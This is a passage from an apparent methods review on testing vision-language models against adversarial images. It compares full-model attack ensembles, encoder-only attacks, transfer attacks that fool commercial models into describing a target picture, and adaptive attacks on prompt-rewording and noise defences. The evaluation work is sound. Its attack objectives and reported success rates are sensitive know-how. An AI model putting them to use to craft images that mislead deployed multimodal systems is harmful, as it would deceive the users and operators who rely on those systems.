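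Higher precision cannot explain the gap on OpenFlamingo, because the single attack ran entirely in single precision, while the ensemble ran mostly in half precision and still produced far lower scores. On LLaVA, precision may have contributed, because only the ensemble used single precision. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* describes the second, single-precision stage as part of a strategy that makes the attack more effective, and cites earlier work as verification. The OpenFlamingo comparison tests the whole pipeline, so it doesn't verify that stage's contribution.

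The number of steps may also explain the difference. On LLaVA, the single attack used 100 steps per image, while the ensemble could run several times as many on an image that was hard to attack. On OpenFlamingo, the budgets may have been similar, since the 2023 attack originally ran for 500 steps and five half-precision runs of 100 steps total the same. If the comparison kept that setting, the ensemble did far better with little or no increase in steps for captions, which suggests that the improvement came from how it used them.

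Repeated attempts alone could produce a large gap between single-attack and ensemble results. On VQAv2 at 8/255, FARE⁴ kept 53% of its clean accuracy under the single attack and 28% under the ensemble. If every correct answer had the same 53% chance of surviving each attack, two independent attacks would leave 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%. In practice, it would take more than two, because some images are harder to attack than others and attacks on the same model are not independent. But the ensemble made several attempts, so it could have produced this gap even if none of them was stronger than the single attack.

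Results on VQAv2 suggest that the choice of target also matters. Allowing larger changes to the image barely improved the single attack on plain CLIP. Malik and colleagues measured accuracies of 34.72% at 2/255, 34.80% at 4/255 and 33.82% at 8/255 in the fully retrained version of LLaVA. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the standard LLaVA-1.5-7B under APGD, with 36.30% at 2/255 and 30.34% at 4/255. The ensemble of Schlarmann and colleagues reduced accuracy to 2.9% and 0.0% at those radii.

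The main obstacle is probably the attack's goal rather than the radius, since accuracy did not keep falling as the radius grew. A larger perturbation doesn't help an untargeted attack once the model has settled on another answer that people also gave. The targeted attack on "Maybe" avoids this problem.

One result in the LLaVA paper fits this explanation but complicates the comparison. To study whether perturbations transfer between models, Malik and colleagues generated images with what they call an ensemble attack and first tested them on the model they were made for, the fully retrained LLaVA with plain CLIP. It still scored 33.42% on VQAv2 at 4/255 and 32.82% at 8/255. In their main comparison, where they trained the language model more lightly, the score under the ensemble at 8/255 was 0%. The lighter training is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two undefended models.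 Perhaps the two ensembles were different, and only one included targeted attacks. Their description mentions several labels and higher precision but no targets for questions, although it says the evaluation follows the earlier pipeline, which does include them. Until somebody checks the code, the size of the question-answering gap for plain CLIP, 26.34% against 0%, is less certain than it looks. The COCO captioning results don't show the same discrepancy, since plain CLIP scored only 2.98 and 1.95 in the transfer test.

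Malik and colleagues tested whether their results held under a different algorithm by using two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the model that combines AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training of the whole model. The results were consistent, and they concluded that the model's robustness is not specific to one attack.

This is weak evidence that other algorithms would add nothing, because averaging with the clean scores halves any difference between attacks. The model's captioning score was 92.1 on clean images and 43.5 under the APGD ensemble, for an average of 67.8. An attack that reduced the adversarial score to 33.5 would have lowered the average by only 5 points, to 62.8. The attacks may also succeed on different images even if their average scores match. The test covers only one model, which had been trained against PGD, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of defence.

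### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what causes the gap, an evaluator could attack the same images at the same radius and change one part of the attack at a time. FARE⁴ would be a good encoder to use because its gap is large in both comparisons. Each run below keeps the lowest score for each image.

| Run | Labels | Starts per label | Steps per start | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
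| A | One | One | 100 | Half |
| B | One | Five | 100 | Half |
| C | Five | One | 100 | Half |
| D | One | One | 500 | Half |
| E | One | One | 100 | Single |

Runs B and C have the same number of attempts and steps, so if the score is clearly lower after C, the additional labels caused the difference. If B and C agree and both are far below A, repetition is enough to lower the score. Comparing B with D shows whether 500 steps work better as five short attempts or one long one, and comparing A with E shows the effect of precision. For questions, a sixth run with 100 half-precision steps towards "Maybe" would allow a comparison between the targeted attack and A.

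The runs total 1,700 steps per image, or 1,800 with the targeted run. Each step takes 0.7 seconds in single precision on LLaVA, so 200 images would take at most 70 hours on one A100. Half precision should be faster, and 50 images would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as FARE⁴'s on captions.

The causes may also interact. Higher precision might help an attack only slightly when the label is poorly chosen, but much more once the pipeline has found a good one. It would therefore also help to run the full ensemble and remove one part at a time, for example by replacing the final single-precision stage with the same number of half-precision steps.

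Saving each image's lowest score after every stage of an ensemble partly shows how much each stage contributes, without extra attack runs. If the average falls from 60 to 25 over the five labels and then to 22 in single precision, the last stage contributed little in that run. The order of the stages matters because a later stage can only reduce the scores that earlier stages left. The single-precision stage might have accounted for much more of the drop if it had run first.

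## Attacks that do not use the whole model's gradients

The single attacks and ensembles described so far follow the gradient of a text's probability back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels. Some evaluations save time by using only the encoder's gradient. When a developer keeps a model's weights secret, evaluators cannot compute any of its gradients, so they make the altered images on a different model and test them on the target model. This is called a transfer attack. In both cases the images stay within the allowed radius, so the scores are still upper bounds on the worst-case score, but these bounds can be loose.

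### Attacking only the encoder

An encoder produces vectors, not captions, so the attack needs a goal that it can compute from those vectors. One possible goal is to turn them away from the vectors of the clean image. If f(x) stands for what the encoder produces for an image x, the attack solves

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and the run has to start from a random point within the radius.

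Another goal uses the texts that CLIP can compare with images. The attack takes a text that fits the image, such as "a photo of a sheep", and makes the image less similar to it than to other texts. Let s_k be the cosine similarity between the altered image and text k, and let y be the fitting text:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) )

The cosine goal doesn't use a question, reference caption or answer, so the same altered images can be used for every task. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2025) compares such an attack with ordinary APGD on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. Each row below is one set of images, and the columns give the model's scores with those images on three datasets.

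| Images made by | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD on COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD on VQAv2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD on OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder-only attack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

APGD images made for one task did much less damage on another. The encoder-only images did more damage than any APGD images made for a different task, and on captions they also did more than the APGD images made for captions. On both question datasets, however, APGD aimed at the answers was clearly stronger than the encoder-only attack.

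The attack is also fast. Mei and colleagues ran 100 steps on COCO in 52 minutes, or about 0.06 seconds per step for each image if they used their usual 500 images. Adding the language model's internal activations to the objective increased the time to 3 hours and 11 minutes and did not lower the COCO score at 4/255 (7.3 with them and 7.1 without).

They also give a mathematical reason why a change in the encoder's output must reach the language model. Suppose the layer between the two multiplies the image vectors by a matrix W. If the attack changes the vectors by Δz, the language model's input changes by Δz·W, and

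‖Δz·W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖

where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W, the least factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Mei and colleagues measured about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so at least 60% of the change gets through. This guarantees a different input to the language model, but not a wrong answer.

### Early results on three models

In 2023 it was unclear whether breaking the encoder was enough to break the whole model. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) used PGD, APGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the encoder to create adversarial images, then tested these images on LLaVA-1.5-13B and on BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which share a different encoder. PGD and APGD ran for 20 steps with a radius of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed radius and searches for a small perturbation that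 changes the encoder's classification.

A caption counted as a success if a text encoder could match it to one of the human captions for the same image. PGD on the image encoder alone lowered LLaVA's success rate from 36.58% to 13.1% and InstructBLIP's from 37.82% to 1.9%.

Their VQAv2 results for LLaVA looked very different. The encoder's accuracy in the table is how often it picks the right class name for the image.

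| Attack | Encoder's accuracy | LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.21 | 78.43 |
| PGD | 31.00 | 64.38 |
| APGD | 30.01 | 67.41 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.92 | 76.79 |
| Carlini–Wagner, stronger setting | 0.04 | 75.16 |

With the stronger setting, the Carlini–Wagner attack made the encoder misclassify practically every image, yet LLaVA lost only about three points. This is probably because the attack is designed to find a small perturbation that makes a wrong class score highest. With the settings that Cui and colleagues used, widening the margin beyond that does not improve the attack's objective. The image vector therefore ends up just across the boundary between two classes, which is enough to cause a misclassification but hardly changes the language model's input.

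The encoder's accuracy is not a reliable way to rank attacks on the full model. In the caption test, APGD left the encoder with 4.2% accuracy and PGD left it with 11.78%, but LLaVA scored slightly higher under APGD (15.7%) than under PGD (13.1%). Reporting only the encoder's accuracy under attack may therefore give very little information about the full model.

Cui and colleagues concluded that the models were fairly robust on question answering, and suggested that a question is safe if it is not about the object under attack. LLaVA lost the most accuracy on questions beginning with "What", such as those about an animal or a colour, and the least on questions beginning with "Is", "Has" or "Can". But the latter are mostly yes/no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 71.59% to 68.77%,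 and Cui and colleagues note that the text is often enough to find the answer. Running the same questions without an image would have shown how much of the accuracy depended on the image.

Another of their experiments shows how far a prompt can inflate the result. The prompt asked the models to name the main object in an image and included a sentence describing the correct object. BLIP2 then scored 98.43% under the strongest APGD attack, higher than its 97.67% on clean images. They suspect that the model ignored the attacked image and took its answer from the description, in which case the score measures how well the model reads a hint in the prompt.

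A better attack on the same encoder removed most of the apparent robustness on VQAv2. Mei and colleagues lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 75.6% to 37.6% at a radius of 4/255, whereas PGD had left accuracy at 64.38% with a radius of 8/255.

### How VEAttack compares with the ensemble

VEAttack's main improvement is to attack the vectors that the language model reads. CLIP's encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, plus a class vector that summarises the image and that CLIP compares with texts. Cui and colleagues attacked this comparison, but LLaVA reads the patch vectors. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, attacking the class vector reduced the COCO score to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors reduced it to 7.1. VQAv2 accuracy fell to 50.0% and 38.4% respectively.

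In their introduction, Mei and colleagues report that performance fell by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on question answering, and that the attack takes an eighth of the ensemble's time. The drops were measured on COCO and TextVQA respectively, and are averages over three undefended models (OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5) at 4/255. On VQAv2, the average fell by only 45.2%, from 66.2% to 36.3%.

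To measure the time saved, Mei and colleagues compared their attack with single APGD and with Schlarmann and colleagues' ensemble on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They estimated the times of both full-model attacks by scaling up from a subset.

| Attack | COCO | Hours | Flickr30k | Hours | TextVQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, 4/255 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble, 4/255 | 3.1 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
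| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

The eightfold speedup on COCO comes from VEAttack's 50-step run at 8/255, twice the ensemble's radius. At the same radius, VEAttack was about five times as fast. The ensemble still lowered scores further on all three datasets, even compared with the larger-radius run. This difference hardly matters for captions from an undefended model, since they are already nearly useless at a score of 7.1.

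On question answering, however, VEAttack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with 38.4% accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255, where Schlarmann and colleagues had reached 0.0% with the ensemble. The bound from the encoder-only attack is therefore at least 38 points too high for this undefended model.

The goal of the attack can explain much of this gap. Turning the image's vectors away from their clean values removes information but doesn't steer the model towards any particular wrong answer. The effect may be close to hiding the photograph, and a model can still get many answers right without it. Mei and colleagues offer a related explanation. They found that answer words placed less attention on the image than caption words did (0.08 compared with 0.10 on average) and more on the prompt (0.47 compared with 0.35). An evaluator can test whether the attack works like hiding the photograph by swapping each test photograph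 for an unrelated one and measuring accuracy. If accuracy is about the same under the encoder-only attack as after the swap, the attack has probably reached the limit of what hiding the image can do.

The choice of distance also affects the result. On VQAv2 at 4/255, VEAttack left 38.4% accuracy with the cosine and 33.2% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence was therefore stronger on this task, although *VEAttack* calls the cosine consistently the strongest. On COCO the cosine was much stronger, leaving a score of 7.1 compared with 34.3 for the divergence. So even among encoder-only attacks, no single setting was strongest on every task.

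### Encoder-only attacks on robust encoders

Mei and colleagues did not run the ensemble alongside VEAttack on robust encoders. They made adversarial images on each of three encoders and tested every set on models using each encoder. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO scores at 8/255.

| LLaVA's encoder | Clean | Images made on CLIP | Images made on TeCoA⁴ | Images made on FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
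| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

The FARE⁴ model scored 48.6 under a direct attack on its encoder but 25.1 on the images made on TeCoA⁴. The second score removes its 23-point lead over the TeCoA⁴ model, which scored 25.3 under a direct attack. Comparing only the direct attacks would make FARE⁴ seem almost twice as robust. The pattern was the same with OpenFlamingo, where FARE⁴ scored 36.4 when Mei and colleagues attacked it directly and 22.6 on the images from TeCoA⁴, while TeCoA⁴ scored 20.8 under a direct attack.

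An attack that uses an encoder's own gradients should do at least as well as one that uses another encoder's, because it could have found the same images. The direct attack on FARE⁴ did worse, so it was far from full strength. Schlarmann and colleagues' results confirm this. Their ensemble had already lowered the score of LLaVA with FARE⁴ to 40.9 at 4/255, and the worst-case score cannot rise as the radius grows. VEAttack's 48.6 at 8/255 is therefore at least 7.7 points too high, apart from differences due to the sample. The images from TeCoA⁴ show that it is at least 23.5 points too high.

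FARE's training may be part of the reason. It minimises how far an attack can move the encoder's output from the clean vector, and VEAttack is designed to cause nearly the same movement. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying only on a test that resembles the training. A full-model attack is instead optimised to make the caption wrong, which may need only a small change in the vectors.

VEAttack therefore cannot replace the ensemble. It comes close for captions on undefended models, where nobody needs a precise figure, but falls well short on VQAv2 and FARE⁴. It can still reduce the compute the ensemble needs if an evaluator runs it first, drops the images whose captions already score below the threshold, and starts the full-model attack on the remaining images from the perturbations VEAttack found. As long as the evaluator keeps the lowest score for each image, the extra stage can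 only tighten the bound.

### Images made on another model

In the same table, a transfer attack using images made on plain CLIP reduced the undefended LLaVA to a score of 3.7 but left the models with robust encoders close to their clean scores. Testing a robust encoder only with such images would wrongly suggest that the defence had solved the problem.

Results on models with other encoders can be misleading in the same way. Mei and colleagues tested mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, whose encoders differ from the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Both models' weights are public, so they could also attack each model's own encoder.

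| Images made on | mPLUG-Owl2, COCO | Qwen-VL, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE⁴ | 88.0 | 101.4 |
| The model's own encoder | 9.1 | 19.3 |

mPLUG-Owl2 keeps less than 7% of its captioning score when the attack uses the right encoder, but 94% on the images made on CLIP, so testing with the CLIP images alone would greatly overstate its robustness. Images made on the robust encoder transferred better than those made on CLIP, a pattern Mei and colleagues found repeatedly. Their explanation is that superficial changes can fool plain CLIP without affecting other encoders, while fooling a robust encoder takes changes that also disrupt others. Even so, both models kept about two thirds or more of their scores on the images from FARE⁴.

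With a commercial model, nobody outside the company can run the attack on the model's own encoder, so evaluators have only the transfer results.

### Commercial models

The early fixed baseline for such models is AttackVLM, from 2023. It takes an ordinary picture and a target picture with different content, and changes the first until an open encoder such as CLIP gives both similar vectors. The attack succeeds if a commercial model, shown the changed picture, describes the target's content. Many later papers kept this design and improved the search. M-Attack compares random crops of the two pictures on several encoders at once. Its successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops at every step, because the gradients of two overlapping crops turned out to point in almost unrelated directions.

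*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks on recent commercial models. The comparison used 100 pairs of pictures, 300 steps and a radius of 16/255. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored how well each reply matched the target's content, and a score that passed the 0.3 threshold counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent. For AttackVLM, it shows the best of three versions, each using a different encoder.

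| Model | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 40 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 22 | 24 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 31 | 85 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5 | 49 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 34 | 88 | 95 | 99 |

An evaluator who ran only AttackVLM would report that each of the six models resists at least 95% of attempts. But M-Attack almost completely breaks three of the same models, and M-Attack-V2 succeeds more than half the time on each of the six.

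The contrast is even larger on GPT-5, an older model. At low reasoning effort, SSA-CWA, another attack from 2023, succeeded on 8% of pairs, M-Attack on 98% and M-Attack-V2 on 100%. Raising the reasoning effort to its highest setting only reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate to 99%.

The attacker's choice of encoders can matter as much as the method. For M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues tried pairs of encoders with the same patch size. These are their success rates, in per cent, on three older commercial models.

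| Encoders used | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 70 | 59 |

When the attack uses encoders with 14-pixel patches, Claude 3.7 looks very robust and Gemini 2.5 Pro defenceless, but with 32-pixel patches Claude is the easier target. Perhaps Claude's encoder processes images much as the large-patch encoders do, but only its developer could check. A comparison of commercial models based on one set of encoders may therefore mainly show which model most resembles those encoders.

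This also makes it hard to say whether newer models have become more robust. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on every pair against GPT-5 but on only 60% against GPT-6 Astra. Astra may be more robust, but Zhao and colleagues chose their encoders using results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the attack may suit older models better. Adding two encoders of other kinds raised the success rate on Astra to 73%, so at least part of the apparent gain in robustness came from the attack's limits. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o for the older models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones.

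### Reading a transfer success rate

These rates depend heavily on which of several reasonable definitions of success a paper uses. Zhao and colleagues used the judge and also counted how many of the target's human-written keywords appeared in the reply. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of pairs according to the judge. At least a quarter of the keywords matched on 69% of pairs, at least half on 50%, and all of them on 20%.

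As with any targeted attack, the model may still describe the image incorrectly when the attack fails, so an evaluator also has to score the replies against the original image.

With 100 pairs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences mean little. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 pairs on every model in the table except Claude. M-Attack-V2's success rates fell to 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, but earlier attacks reached at most 36% on these models, so the large gaps between attacks remained. The order of Astra and Luna, however, no longer depended on the attack. With 100 pairs, M-Attack had succeeded less often on Luna than on Astra (24% compared with 40%), while M-Attack-V2 had succeeded more often on Luna. With 1,000 pairs, both attacks succeeded slightly more often on Luna.

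The figures also vary between runs. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, with 100 pairs and apparently the same settings, different tables in the paper list 58%, 72% and 76%. The team queried the newer models with the models' default random sampling, which may explain some of the variation. An evaluator can estimate the effect of sampling by sending the same images several times and reporting the spread.

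Most results for open models use a radius of 4/255 or 8/255, while transfer attacks commonly use 16/255. At 4/255, no attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 20% of pairs against the three GPT-6 models, although M-Attack-V2 still reached 57% on Grok 4.7. The low rates on the GPT-6 models don't show that they are robust at 4/255, because nobody has published the result of an attack that uses their gradients.

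### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful encoder-only or transfer attack counts as much as any other successful attack. When such an attack fails, the next step is to find out where it failed.

For a transfer attack, the evaluator should first test the adversarial images on the encoder or model used to make them. If the images fail on both that model and the tested one, the attack was too weak to measure the tested model's robustness. If they succeed on the first and fail on the second, the perturbations didn't transfer. This can happen even when the tested model has almost no robustness, as with mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL.

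For an encoder-only attack, the evaluator can measure how far the attack moved the image's vectors. If they hardly moved, either the encoder is robust or the search was poor, and images altered by attacking a different robust encoder may help to tell which, as they did for FARE⁴. If the vectors moved a long way but the answers stayed correct, the questions may be answerable without the image, or the movement may not affect the information needed to answer them. Either way, only an attack through the whole model can show whether a different change in the vectors would have produced a wrong answer.

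An evaluator who has the weights has no good reason to stop when a low-compute attack fails. Running a full-model attack on 50 of the images on which it failed, even with a modest number of steps, tests robustness much better than trying the same low-compute attack on more images.

For a closed model, a failed attack supports, at most, a claim about one particular attacker. If AttackVLM with a named encoder fails on all 100 pairs at 16/255, its true success rate on similar pictures is probably below 3%. This is useful to someone who expects attackers to download that tool and use it unchanged. It doesn't show that the model would resist a better tool, and it can go out of date even if the model stays the same. GPT-6 Luna's resistance rate on the original 100 pairs was 76% under M-Attack and 24% under that attack's successor. Companies that want to make a stronger claim about their own models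 have the weights, so they can run the full-model attack and publish the settings and scores.

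## Testing defences that act when the model is used

A robust encoder is part of the model, so an attack that follows the model's gradients automatically takes it into account. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and act only when the model is used. They reword the prompt, add noise to the image, or ask the model several questions and combine the answers. They are attractive because they require no training, but testing them with a fixed attack can greatly overstate how well they work.

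The attack optimised the image for a different computation from the one that produces the answer. Let f(x, c) be the model's output for an image x and a prompt c. A standard attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes f(x + δ, c) wrong. If the defence changes the prompt to c′ and transforms the image with T, the user gets f(T(x + δ), c′) instead. In effect, the evaluator has run a transfer attack from the undefended system to the defended one, although both have the same weights. The perturbation may fail even if another perturbation within the same radius would have succeeded.

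### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. If the defence always puts the same sentence before the question, the evaluator only has to include that sentence in the prompt when computing the loss. This adds almost no compute to the attack.

Random defences are harder to attack, because the attacker can't know which noise or paraphrase the defence will draw. The usual solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises the average loss over the possible draws:

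maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: E_T[ L(f(T(x + δ)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ_j L(f(T_j(x + δ)), y)

Here y is the attack label, and T₁ … T_m are m random draws of the transformation, usually redrawn at every step. The same formula works for random changes to the prompt.

Suppose a defence replaces the question with one of three paraphrases, and the model answers wrongly whenever the loss is above 3. The table gives invented losses for two perturbations.

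| Perturbation | Original question | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Average over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A standard attack selects A because it has the higher loss on the original question, and the defence appears to work every time. EOT selects B, which makes the model answer wrongly whichever paraphrase the defence draws.

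EOT with m draws multiplies the compute for each step by m. At 0.7 seconds per step on LLaVA, 100 steps with ten draws take about 12 minutes per image, or four days for 500 images. With too few draws, the averaged gradient may still be mostly noise, so the evaluator should repeat the attack on a few dozen images with more draws and check whether the score falls further.

The score also depends on the draws, so the evaluator should generate several answers for each altered image and average their scores. In an ensemble evaluation, the evaluator should pick the worst perturbation using one set of draws and score it on another. Otherwise, the lowest score may partly reflect an unlucky draw.

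Some defences run their own optimisation for each image. TAPT and R-TPT, two methods from 2025 that *PDA* describes, tune CLIP's prompt at inference using the model's predictions on several views of the image. An adaptive attacker would have to either compute gradients through the tuning, or repeat the tuning every few attack steps and hold the prompt fixed in between.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against defences that use randomness in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

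Developers of defences then began to run adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case score, so it needs the same strength checks as any other attack.

### A defence made of words

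In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) proposed rewording the prompt as a low-compute alternative to adversarial training. They tested two sizes of LLaVA, both with plain CLIP, on 1,000 examples each from COCO and VQAv2 at a radius of 8/255. They ran the one-step FGSM attack, 100 steps of PGD and 100 steps of APGD, and reported each separately. Their description suggests that they made the altered images using the original prompt, then showed the model the same images with other prompts.

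The original captioning prompt was "Provide a short caption for this image." Each variant added a prefix: a statement that the image is adversarially perturbed, a statement that it could be, an unrelated sentence about clouds over a forgotten city, or a string of random characters. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

| Added text | 7B, clean | 7B, APGD | 13B, clean | 13B, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
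| None | 119.02 | 12.54 | 123.71 | 6.98 |
| Image is perturbed | 64.11 | 54.05 | 122.10 | 114.65 |
| Image could be perturbed | 112.78 | 91.46 | 125.28 | 113.54 |
| Unrelated sentence | 108.00 | 88.45 | 120.72 | 111.13 |
| Random characters | 120.90 | 94.61 | 120.49 | 111.69 |

On the 13B model, every variant restored the score to within about 13 points of its clean value. Taken at face value, this result suggests that adding a few words works better than any robust encoder in the earlier comparisons.

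However, the random characters protected the 7B model better than either warning, so the meaning of the warning can't explain the protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their inputs when the relationship between those inputs is unclear. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations worked mainly with the exact prompt the attack had optimised them for.

The other attacks support this explanation. With the original prompt, the 13B model scored 106.40 under FGSM and 6.98 under APGD. When the prompt stated that the image could be perturbed, the scores were 114.48 and 113.54, so 100 steps of APGD did hardly more damage than a single step of FGSM. The additional steps had apparently improved the attack only for the original prompt.

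The question-answering results are similar. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had another language model rewrite the VQAv2 questions. Simple rephrasing raised the 7B model's accuracy under APGD from 26.73% to 48.84%. Accuracy rose to about 50% with two other versions, in which the instructions to the rewriter mentioned an adversarial image, but here LLaVA received the warning only if the rewriter happened to repeat it. Making the questions longer raised accuracy under attack only to 42.24% and lowered clean accuracy from 70.00% to 57.14%.

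The attack was also weak with the original prompt. On COCO, the 7B model scored 12.54 under APGD at 8/255 and 13.88 at 16/255, although the worst-case score cannot rise with the radius. At 4/255, a version of the model with lower image resolution scored 87.07, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack ensemble reduced LLaVA with plain CLIP to 3.1 at the same radius.

### The retest

Malik and colleagues repeated the captioning test with their ensemble.

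| | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA 7B and 13B with plain CLIP | LLaVA 7B with plain CLIP or a robust encoder |
| Captioning images | 1,000 from COCO | 500 each from COCO and Flickr30k |
| Attack | FGSM, PGD and APGD, reported separately | APGD ensemble |
| Radius | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 7B with plain CLIP, original prompt | 12.54 | 1.09 |
| 7B with plain CLIP, other prompts | 54.05 to 94.61 | Marginal gains |

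Malik and colleagues chart the scores for the changed prompts and describe the gains for the model with plain CLIP as marginal. They conclude that rewording alone is not enough against strong attacks. Under the single attack, the random characters had restored about three quarters of the 7B model's lost captioning score.

Malik and colleagues also tested the prompts on two LLaVA models that use AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder that did far better than FARE⁴ in their comparison, one with adversarial training of the rest of the model and one without. With the original prompt, these models scored 43.47 and 41.57 under the ensemble. The changed prompts raised both scores, and Malik and colleagues recommend rewording prompts as well as using a robust encoder.

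This retest used a stronger attack but apparently not an adaptive one, since Malik and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the modified prompts might get around them. This hardly matters for plain CLIP, where the ensemble broke the defence without using the new prompts, perhaps because attacking several captions produces perturbations that depend less on the exact wording. It matters a lot for the robust models, because their extra gains come from a test in which the attack optimised for one prompt and the model received another. Those gains may disappear once the loss includes the new prompt, and checking this would take no more compute than the original test.

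### Random noise

Malik and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the image before LLaVA with plain CLIP processes it. They assume the attacker knows the model's weights and gradients but not what the user does to the image. They call this a black-box setting, although the term usually means the attacker doesn't have the weights. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who puts altered images on the web without knowing who will use them, but less so if many users adopt the same published defence.

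To make the test harder, they added EOT to their ensemble, so the attack averaged the loss over several noisy versions of the image. The noise range covered the one used in the defence. They report that the defence's noise still raised the scores from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models and left clean scores largely intact. "Comparable" is imprecise here, because the average captioning scores of their robust models under the ordinary ensemble range from about 7 to more than 40.

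This is better evidence than the prompt results because the attack accounted for the noise. But Malik and colleagues state that the gains do not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, and they present noise only as a practical defence against less informed ones. An attacker could strengthen the EOT attack by averaging over more draws, running it for longer or choosing a better target, such as the "Maybe" answer in the FARE pipeline.

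Their explanation for the defence also depends on the attack. They think an attack pushes the image's features into an unstable region, and that noise moves them back towards the features of the clean image. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise. For their robust model, it was about 0.95 at every noise level.

These figures describe the perturbations that one attack found. EOT looks for perturbations that noise doesn't undo, so a successful EOT attack would show little or no such recovery. The measurement would therefore be most informative on images from the strongest available EOT attack, with the similarity reported for several numbers of draws. If similarity after noise keeps falling as the number of draws increases, the attack has not yet reached full strength.

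### PDA and its adaptive test

PDA varies the text instead of the image. For VQAv2, GPT-4.1-mini writes five paraphrases of the question and splits each into three simpler questions about single visual facts. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions, GPT-4.1-mini combines each group of three answers into one, and the majority of the five results is the final answer. *PDA* takes the idea from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the result, but PDA has no such guarantee, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks.

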